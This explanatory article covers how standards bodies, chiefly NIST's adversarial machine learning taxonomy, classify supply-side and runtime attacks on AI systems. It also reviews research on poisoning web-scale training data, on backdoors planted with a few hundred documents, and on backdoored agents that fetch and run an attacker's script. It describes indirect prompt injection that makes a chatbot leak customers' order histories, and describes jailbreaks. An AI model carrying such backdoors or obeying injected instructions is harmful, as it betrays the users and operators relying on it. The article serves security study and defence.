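# Supply-side and runtime threats to AI systems in standards and risk taxonomies

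## What an AI system is built from, and who writes the guidance

Standards bodies and security agencies sort many attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems into supply-side and runtime threats. A supply-side threat enters through something the system is built from or depends on, such as training data, a ready-made model, code or a hosted service. A runtime threat enters while the deployed system is operating, through the messages it receives, the documents it retrieves or the tools it uses. The distinction matters in practice because different parties control these points of entry. A company that rents a language model can filter what its customers type, but it usually cannot inspect the model's training data.

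Documents use different names for these threats. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies the ways an adversary can attack an AI system. It uses "training-time attacks" for the supply side. For runtime, it uses "deployment-time attacks" for predictive AI, which outputs labels or values as a spam filter does, and "inference-time attacks" for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. It lists "supply chain attacks" under a separate heading. Other authors prefer "development-time" and "runtime". These labels overlap but do not match exactly. "Training-time" describes when an attack happens and "supply chain" how it reaches the system, so tampering by an employee with the firm's own training data is clearly a training-time attack but only doubtfully a supply chain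 attack.

### From raw data to daily use

*A world first* (ETSI, 2026) lists a customer-service chatbot among the use cases in the guide to ETSI's AI security standard. Suppose a retailer wants such a chatbot and builds it on another company's model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and write the application, more so than with predictive AI.

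The model's developer first gathers text, much of it from public websites. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data to make the best use of computing power. Checking the data by hand can become impossible at such volumes, as Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow noted in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anyone who can publish on a scraped website can alter part of this material. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so a stranger who buys one of the listed domains can control what later downloaders receive from it. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

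In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of this text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. This produces a foundation model, a general model on which other firms can base many applications. This step uses code and machines from outside the developer. Training code uses third-party libraries, often open source. Someone who can change one of these libraries, or a contractor who runs the training for the developer, can tamper with the model without touching the data. They might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Data poisoning can also plant a backdoor.

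A freshly pre-trained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People wrote ideal answers, and OpenAI trained the model on them. People then compared answers, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers with high scores. The data for these steps is small and high-quality, but developers sometimes recruit large numbers of outside people to supply it, and any of them could submit poisoned examples.

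The retailer can obtain the model in two ways. The developer may host it and sell access through an application programming interface (API), in which case the retailer relies on a service that it cannot inspect and that the developer can change. Or the developer may publish the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download and modify. The retailer can then run and adapt the model itself, but so can others, and the copy it downloads may come from someone who has tampered with it. Model poisoning means altering a model's parameters or code to introduce a flaw that anyone using the model inherits.

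Next, the retailer's engineers integrate the model into their own systems. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and may fine-tune the model again on old customer correspondence. They connect the model to the order database and to email through an orchestration library, which is code that passes material between the model and other software. They may also add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents when a query arrives and places them in the model's input, so that the chatbot can answer from current policy. If the model also chooses and carries out actions with tools over several steps, such as finding an order, checking the returns policy and issuing a refund, the system is an agent.

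Each library, plugin and database may have a different supplier, and each supplier can alter what it supplies. The AI supply chain is all the outside parties and components the system depends on, including these suppliers, the dataset publishers, the model's developer, the hardware makers and the hosting firms. To check this chain, the retailer would need each component's provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from and what people have done to it. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that existing standards did not seem to address the traceability of data and AI components.

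Once the chatbot is in service, software builds a new input for every answer by joining the system prompt, the conversation so far, the latest question and any retrieved documents into a single text, which the model processes as a whole. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands in a field meant for data.

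The customer controls one part of that text, and a customer who writes malicious input there is carrying out a direct prompting attack. If the chatbot also retrieves product pages that a supplier can edit, or reviews that anyone can post, a third party can hide instructions in them for the system to process at runtime. This is indirect prompt injection. The consequences depend on whether the retailer's software displays the answer on a web page or turns it into a command that runs without human supervision. Predictive systems face a different runtime attack called evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a deployed model makes a wrong prediction. For example, a thief might adjust an order until the retailer's fraud detector passes it.

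The same item can pose either kind of threat. A tampered help-centre article is a supply-side threat if the retailer fine-tunes the model on it, and a runtime threat if the chatbot fetches it while answering a customer. Vassilev and colleagues therefore record the attacker capability as well as the stage. This capability is what the attacker can change or query, which may be training data, model parameters, source code, the resources the system reads while running, or the model's inputs.

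### Kinds of document and their force

Documents that give guidance on these threats differ widely in authority. Taxonomies are not binding, and Vassilev and colleagues state that theirs sets no legal requirement and gives no legal defence. They offer it as a common language for later standards and practice guides. They leave out failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and refer readers to older cybersecurity taxonomies for conventional attacks on the underlying computers.

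A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the harms or failures that an organisation should manage, whether or not an adversary causes them. If the retailer's chatbot invents a refund rule unprompted, the event belongs in a risk taxonomy but not in an attack taxonomy. Bezombes and colleagues similarly distinguish a narrow sense of AI cybersecurity, which covers protection against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, from a broad sense that adds qualities such as accuracy, human oversight and explainability. They do not treat the two as separable in practice, since the people who oversee a system for ordinary errors may also be the first to notice an attack.

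Unlike taxonomies, voluntary guidelines recommend what to do. The UK government's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* and its *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice* are examples. Ignoring them is not in itself illegal, but a customer may ask for compliance in a contract.

A technical standard sets out requirements that a standards organisation has formally agreed, worded so that someone can check a product or an organisation against them. ETSI drew on the two UK documents to write a technical specification, TS 104 223. It later made the specification a full European Standard, EN 304 223, after gathering comments through national standards bodies in more than 30 countries. The standard has 13 principles covering five life-cycle stages, from design to end of life. ETSI calls it, in its own magazine, the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI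 life cycle.

Standards are voluntary too, until a law or a contract refers to them. In the EU, this can happen through harmonisation, in which the European Commission formally cites a standard in support of a law. A product that meets the cited standard is then presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. The title "European Standard" does not by itself give EN 304 223 this effect. Checking whether a product meets the requirements is called conformity assessment, and is done by the organisation or by an outside body.

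Control catalogues are more detailed. A control is a safeguard that an organisation can show to be working, such as a rule on who may change a model's weights, with a log as evidence that the rule is followed. NIST's general catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, applies to all kinds of information systems. US federal agencies have to use it, while private companies do so by choice or by contract. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("Super Intelligence" being the US government's new official term for AI) is a project to produce five overlays, which would cover assistants based on generative models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The retailer would use the overlay for assistants, and its model supplier would use the one for developers. NIST issued a concept paper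 in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026, but in October 2026 it still described the overlays as work to come.

Only law is binding whether or not anyone consents to it. The main example in this field is the EU AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems include cybersecurity.

### The issuing bodies

Four of the bodies are national. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and guidelines but cannot penalise companies for ignoring them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, advises British organisations on security. Its Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), combines intelligence work with public security advice. China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) drafts the national cybersecurity standards.

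The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies and committees. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on computing, in which subcommittee SC 27 handles security and SC 42 handles AI. Europe's regional organisations are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies as well as public bodies. CEN and CENELEC run joint committees under the name CEN-CENELEC, and two standing agreements allow them to adopt ISO and IEC standards as European ones. Bezombes and colleagues explain that the joint committee JTC 13 adopts security standards, mainly from SC 27, while JTC 21 adopts AI standards, mainly from SC 42. According to ETSI, JTC 21 is also responsible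 for the standards that will underpin the EU AI Act.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers publish free security guidance, including ranked lists of common weaknesses. MITRE is an American non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Security teams use the work of both, but neither organisation is a national or international authority or can make its work compulsory.

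These organisations borrow heavily from one another. ETSI's standard grew out of British guidance. People from US government offices, Northeastern University, the network company Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute wrote NIST's taxonomy, which NIST plans to use in its overlays. When two documents divide the threats in the same way, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since one may have taken the division from the other.

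### "AI" and "Super Intelligence" in US documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the text that the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They need not alter documents they have already issued.

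NIST began changing its wording at once. The landing page for its AI work dates from 2017 but had its new title, *Super intelligence*, by 30 September 2026. On 20 October NIST renamed the overlay project, previously called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", citing the order. The 2025 taxonomy keeps the old wording.

The order's new term, "super intelligence" (SI), so far covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The order also starts work on a new definition for Congress to consider, and the commentary warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards and state laws. Unless Congress acts, a NIST overlay for "SI agents" and an ETSI standard for "AI systems" concern the same technology.

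## How NIST classifies attacks by stage

NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, and knowledge of the system.

A supplier could attack the retailer's chatbot by hiding an instruction in a product page. The chatbot retrieves the page while answering a customer and sends that customer's order history to the supplier. The system is generative, and the attack happens at deployment because the developer has already finished training the model. The supplier's goal is to breach privacy, and its capability is control over a document that the system reads. It needs hardly any knowledge of the model. If the supplier had instead added poisoned examples to the retailer's fine-tuning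 data to get the same order history, the goal would be the same, but the stage and the capability would be different.

The type of system determines which goals and capabilities apply, so Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive and generative AI in separate halves of the document. Four dimensions remain in the predictive half, and Vassilev (2025) also counts four in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk on the new edition. The halves overlap considerably because data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction (working out a model's parameters or architecture by querying it) affect both kinds of system.

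An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. This is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test systems against the worst possible adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the same interface as ordinary users, which makes black-box attacks the most practical. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the architecture but not the parameters.

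Attackers can learn more about a model through model extraction, which is often a step towards stronger attacks that depend on knowing the parameters. They can also develop an attack on a substitute model that they can inspect fully, then try it on the real target. Openly published weights help with this because some malicious prompts that work on an open model also work on closed ones.

### Training-time and deployment-time attacks

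In predictive AI, an algorithm learns a model from data during training, and the model makes predictions about new data during deployment. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, their labels, the model's parameters or the training code. Vassilev and colleagues call the resulting attacks poisoning. After deployment, an attacker can attempt evasion, query the model for information about its training data or parameters, or slow it down with inputs that require unusually large amounts of computation.

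For generative AI, the training stage includes pre-training and fine-tuning, and the attacks on it are data poisoning and model poisoning. Inference-time attacks include direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

An attack's stage is when the attacker acts, and the harm may come much later. For instance, an attack on availability can begin during training, but people usually feel its effects after deployment. The stage also doesn't determine when to defend against the attack. Direct prompting attacks happen at runtime, but Vassilev and colleagues list countermeasures for pre-training, post-training, evaluation and deployment.

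Some attacks fit the two stages poorly. Vassilev and colleagues classify model poisoning as a training-time attack, but they also describe it as directly modifying a trained model. For example, an attacker might download a published model, tamper with its weights and upload the altered copy for others to use. This happens after training but before anyone deploys the altered copy, so the classification works only if "training-time" means any time before deployment.

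Fine-tuning circumvention is harder to classify by stage. The attacker trains a released model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, using either published weights or a fine-tuning service that the developer sells. This is technically training, but it happens after release, and the attacker is often a user of the model. Vassilev and colleagues say which capability the attack requires but do not assign it to a stage.

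Attacks on systems that keep learning after release are similarly hard to classify by stage. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. The users only sent messages to a deployed system, but Vassilev and colleagues count the case as a poisoning attack because those messages were also training data.

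The word "poisoning" doesn't reliably indicate the stage of an attack, either. In "knowledge base poisoning", an attacker plants a document in the database that a RAG system searches. This changes what the model reads but not the model itself, so Vassilev and colleagues class it as a form of indirect prompt injection, an inference-time attack.

### The attacker's goals

Vassilev and colleagues give three goals for attacks on predictive AI (availability, integrity and privacy) and add misuse for generative AI.

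An attack on availability disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Someone can do this without taking the system offline, for example by poisoning a spam filter until it blocks so much legitimate mail that the owner can no longer use it.

An attack on integrity makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. The retailer's fraud detector might approve one thief's orders while working normally for everyone else. With generative systems, attackers can exploit people's trust in the output, for example by making a research assistant recommend a fraudulent product.

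Researchers in this field use "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies use "confidentiality", and the term covers the secrecy of the model as well as the protection of people in the data. Privacy attacks therefore include model extraction and several attacks on training data. Reconstruction recovers the content of training records. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training set, which can be damaging in itself if the set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease. Property inference reveals facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of records from one demographic group. Attacks on generative systems can also expose the system prompt, the documents in a RAG database and whatever the user has told the chatbot.

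Misuse means getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. A customer who talks the retailer's chatbot into writing a phishing email has misused it, even though the service remains available to everyone else and no data has leaked. This kind of direct prompting attack is a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues classify the techniques for evading restrictions rather than the harms developers want to prevent, because the same technique often works for many kinds of harm and on many models.

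An attacker can use one technique for several goals. Indirect prompt injection, for example, can block a chatbot's search function, falsify its summaries or send a user's data to a third party. The goal alone also does not reveal the stage of an attack. Poisoning and evasion can both violate integrity, so a defender who knows only that integrity has failed cannot tell whether to examine the training data or the latest inputs.

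### The attacker's capabilities

Attacker capabilities are more useful for separating supply-side from runtime threats, because each one refers to something the attacker can access. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI, and three appear in both lists. The table mentions federated learning, in which several parties train one model together by sending updates to a central server.

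| Capability | Type of AI | What the attacker can do | Attacks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Insert or alter some training examples | Data poisoning, including targeted and backdoor poisoning |
| Model control | Both | Change the parameters, for example through malicious updates in federated learning, a fine-tuning service or open weights | Model poisoning; for generative AI, also fine-tuning circumvention |
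| Query access | Both | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Predictive: black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, privacy attacks that need no inside knowledge. Generative: prompt injection, prompt extraction, model extraction |
| Source code control | Predictive | Change the training algorithm's code, including third-party libraries | Backdoor poisoning |
| Label limit | Predictive | Supply training examples but not their labels | Clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoors |
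| Testing data control | Predictive | Alter the inputs to a deployed model | Evasion; setting off a backdoor |
| Resource control | Generative | Alter documents or web pages that the system reads at runtime | Indirect prompt injection |

Training data control and source code control are supply-side capabilities, while testing data control, resource control and query access are runtime capabilities. An attacker with query access learns more from a service that returns probabilities with each answer, and can do more with one that lets users adjust how the model generates text. Backdoor poisoning through data is the only attack in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment.

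Model control can fall under either supply-side or runtime threats. A supplier who ships an altered model poses a supply-side threat to the retailer. A user who fine-tunes an open model to remove its refusals has the same capability but has not attacked a supply chain. Whether outsiders have this capability depends partly on how the developer releases the model.

Unlike the others, label limit is a restriction on the attacker, who can contribute examples but cannot decide how the developer labels them. This happens with malware detectors when anyone can submit a file to a shared database and antivirus software then labels it. Attacks under this limit are called "clean-label". They usually need more poisoned examples than attacks in which the adversary also chooses the labels, but they are more realistic because they assume a less capable attacker.

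The generative list omits source code control, although generative systems also depend on outside code. For example, none of the four generative capabilities covers tampering with the orchestration library that connects the retailer's chatbot to its order database. Vassilev and colleagues name third-party software and plugins as supply-chain dependencies, but they probably leave such tampering out of the list because they regard it as conventional software compromise. If so, the two lists are inconsistent, because the predictive list explicitly includes third-party libraries.

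### The index of attacks

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. In his talk, Vassilev said the index lets people refer precisely to attacks and their countermeasures. He also expected it to help companies build products that check compliance, and to support a future programming interface to the taxonomy. In a bulletin on the new edition, NIST said the index would make communication between practitioners more consistent. The table lists the full index without the "NISTAML" prefix.

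| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
| Integrity violations (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
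| Privacy compromises (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
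| Misuse violations (.04) | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

The identifiers don't indicate the stage, so readers who want a list of training-time attacks have to compile it from the text. The section has 23 different identifiers under the five headings. Judging by their descriptions, eight cover training-time attacks (.011, .012, .013, .021, .023, .024, .026 and .051), 14 cover attacks on deployed systems, and one, .037, is ambiguous.

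Several entries look inconsistent, but NIST has acknowledged one error in the index. Since 3 June 2025, its web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, which NIST will correct in a future update. NIST does not specify the error. Page x contains all of the predictive entries and the generative entries for availability, while the other generative entries are on page xi. An inconsistency found only on page x may therefore be the acknowledged error, but the notice does not cover inconsistencies on page xi or in the main text.

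The heading "Supply chain attacks" is on both pages. The other four headings name what an attacker wants, but a supply chain is a route for an attack. Vassilev and colleagues never call it a goal in the main text, and their two diagrams, which group attacks by goal, have no group for it. The heading is probably deliberate, because .05 also appears beside the relevant passages of the text. This mix of goals and routes does little harm if readers use the index only to find those passages, but it matters more if someone counts incidents by heading. A third-party model with a backdoor that leaks customer data belongs under both privacy and supply chain, so the count will either include it twice or lose one of the two facts.

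The heading is also narrower in the index than in the text. The section on supply chain attacks has subsections on data poisoning and model poisoning, but only model poisoning has a supply-chain identifier. Vassilev and colleagues discuss buying web domains listed in a training dataset as a supply chain attack, yet searching a list of incidents for .05 will miss such a case, because data poisoning has only the number .013. The omission appears in both the predictive half of the index (page x) and the generative half (page xi), so both pages would need correcting.

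Model poisoning has three identifiers: .011 when it damages availability, .026 when it damages integrity and .051 when it comes through a supplier. Giving each effect its own number is reasonable, but the index does not do so consistently. Clean-label poisoning has the same number, .012, under both availability and integrity, and data poisoning has .013 under both in the generative half. All three identifiers for model poisoning are on page x, so they could be what NIST intends to correct. Until then, someone recording a poisoned model may need two numbers, one for the effect and one for the route. For generative AI only .051 is available, so the effect goes unrecorded.

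The identifier .037 has two meanings. In the index, it refers to "training data attacks" under privacy. In the text, it appears beside a paragraph on "training-time attacks", which covers data and model poisoning and does not mention loss of privacy. Attacks that extract training data are covered separately under .038. This looks like a mistake, and the notice does not account for it because neither place is on page x. Anyone who cites .037 should also name the attack they mean.

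The index also omits two identifiers that appear in the text: .016, for attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection, and .017, for injected instructions that set the model a time-consuming task. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction from large language models, but the generative half of the index leaves it out. Fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier. Human readers can work around these problems by consulting the text, but the compliance software Vassilev hopes for would need a corrected list.

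### What the taxonomy leaves out

Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, not conventional attacks on the underlying computers. They include working out a model's weights by querying it, but exclude breaking into a server and copying them. The owner suffers much the same loss either way, so a company that uses only this taxonomy to plan its defences could overlook the simpler theft from a server.

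NIST does not keep to this boundary throughout. Under model extraction, it includes research that recovered simple neural networks from a device's electromagnetic emissions, and research that used Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses memory to disturb neighbouring cells. Both methods exploit hardware rather than the statistics of learning.

The taxonomy also excludes failures without an adversary, which Vassilev calls "inherent" risks. His examples include errors, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and implementation flaws. He refers readers to other standards for these risks, such as NIST's secure software development profile for generative AI. If an agent deletes a customer's orders, the taxonomy covers the deletion if someone caused it with a hidden instruction, but not if the agent misunderstood a request. An investigator may not know the cause at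 first.

NIST's incident-response guidance may classify misuse differently from its 2025 taxonomy. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part of its updated guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The 2025 taxonomy treats enabling misuse as an attacker's goal, and so includes it among attacks. Depending on the guidance's final wording, a successful jailbreak could therefore count as an attack in the taxonomy but be grouped with malfunctions in the guidance.

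The taxonomy also includes no guidance on how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues say this depends too much on the application, and they deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide whether to use a system given the known attacks. They do not claim to cover even their own field completely, since they counted more than 11,000 papers on it from 2021 to July 2024.

### Earlier editions and the missing update

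NIST began this work in October 2019, when it published a draft taxonomy for comment (NIST, 2019). In March 2023 it replaced that with the first draft of AI 100-2. The finished first edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, has 2023 in its number, but NIST published it in January 2024. That edition already had the same five dimensions and the division between predictive and generative AI. It had no index, so the problems with identifiers are new.

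The first edition (2023) called the fourth goal "abuse". Vassilev told SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that his team changed this to "misuse" to handle a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. SC Media adds that the renamed class covers jailbreaks, data poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention, but the index lists only prompt injection under it. The first edition also had a subsection on abuse in its discussion of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. The second edition drops that subsection and discusses misuse mainly as something the system's own user attempts.

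The treatment of supply chain attacks changed more. Vassilev and colleagues originally divided them into poisoning and "deserialization" vulnerabilities, which are flaws in how software loads a saved model. Some common model file formats let an attacker include code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The 2025 edition has separate subsections on data poisoning and model poisoning but none on deserialization. This fits its narrower scope, since malicious code in a file does not exploit the model's statistical properties. Vassilev still warned of deserialization in his 2025 talk, citing known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and in pickle, a common format for saved models. A retailer that downloads an open model therefore still has to guard against this attack, even though the current edition does not classify it.

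In 2025, NIST also added a section on agent security and a list of benchmarks for measuring how vulnerable models are. The section on agents is short, and Vassilev and colleagues describe research on agent security as still at an early stage. They treat agents as exposed to the existing attacks on generative systems and do not create a separate class of attacks for them. They consider the consequences worse because agents can act through their tools.

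When NIST (2025) announced the current edition on 24 March 2025, it said it planned to update the report every year, but in November 2026 the web page for Vassilev and colleagues still listed no newer edition. The only revision listed there was a corrected file of 1 April 2025, which updated the authors' affiliations and improved the figures' alt text. NIST posted the notice about page x two months after that revision and has still not corrected the index.

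## Supply-side attacks and the defences against them

The retailer's chatbot can inherit a flaw from poisoned training data, a poisoned pre-trained model, a file or software package that runs malicious code, or a compromised hosted service. Each route needs different checks. A malware scanner may find code hidden in a model file, but it cannot find a behaviour the model learned from poisoned text, because it exists only as a pattern in billions of numbers.

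### How attackers get into web-scale datasets

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so in practice.

"Split-view poisoning" means buying expired domains that are still on a dataset's list of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets distributed as lists of this kind and calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images. They bought six expired domains from each dataset to see whether people were still downloading the images, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

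Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model misclassified the picture they targeted in 60% of trials. When they instead tried to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

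Cryptographic hashes protect against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The publisher lists a hash beside each address, and the downloading software recomputes it and discards files that don't match. But websites also resize and recompress images for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within about five months of its release, and a strict check would discard all of them. Hashes also help only if someone checks them, and nearly all third-party download tools ignored the hashes that came with two older datasets of faces. Six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks after Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers.

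A hash doesn't help if the attacker alters the data before the publisher computes the hash. Carlini and colleagues call their second attack "frontrunning", and their main example is Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular article.

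Suppose Wikipedia is due to copy an article about a medicine into a snapshot at 14:05. An attacker inserts a false dose at 14:04, and a volunteer removes it at 14:08. The live article is correct again, but the snapshot permanently contains the false dose. Wikipedia then publishes the snapshot with a hash computed from the whole file. A developer who downloads the file a year later recomputes the hash and gets a match. The match proves that nobody has changed the file since publication, but the false dose was already in it. Checking a model's hash has the same limitation, because an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can publish a correct hash with it.

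To prevent frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. The delay works only for edits that a moderator notices, and many websites have no moderators.

Wikipedia is also a small target. It accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comment sections instead, where an attacker can post text on many websites automatically. Most of that text never reaches a model, so they estimated the chance that it does:

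P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

They obtained the first number by scanning 181,857 crawled pages for comment sections. For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved pages with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the same extraction and filtering software that developers use. The resulting 0.13% is probably too high for a real attack, because they treated every page with comments as open to the attacker, whereas some sites require a login or remove spam. The same method showed that online advertisements are not a practical route, since the crawler does not save their text.

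### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. In a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, that share would be 11 billion tokens, which few attackers could write and publish. If the share determined whether an attack succeeded, large models would be safer because developers train them on more text.

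Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They trained 72 models in all, using three random seeds for each setup and training some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text.

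Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and they considered an attack successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

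Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They needed about as many poisoned examples to create this backdoor with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. If someone has slipped poisoned messages into the retailer's old customer correspondence, adding more genuine messages probably won't prevent the backdoor.

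Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 documents with their own estimate of how many comments survive. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages. Only 3.4% of pages have comment sections, so the attacker would have to post roughly 6,300 comments, which is easy for a bot.

However, the combination makes the attack look easier than it is. The documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments contain far less poison than 250 documents. Gibberish is also relatively easy to remove. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting eliminated gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the poison that consisted of false claims in ordinary language.

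### Whether backdoors survive later training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the training that follows pre-training overwrites a backdoor. Three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect after the usual fine-tuning on ideal answers and human preferences. The attack that makes a model produce gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned.

Souly and colleagues did not test their backdoors against realistic fine-tuning, but they did continue pre-training one model on clean text after teaching it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors are more likely to persist in large models, but they had planted theirs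 after pre-training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a poisoning attack through the whole sequence from web text to working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with only clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a terminal. When the backdoor is triggered, the agent downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model.

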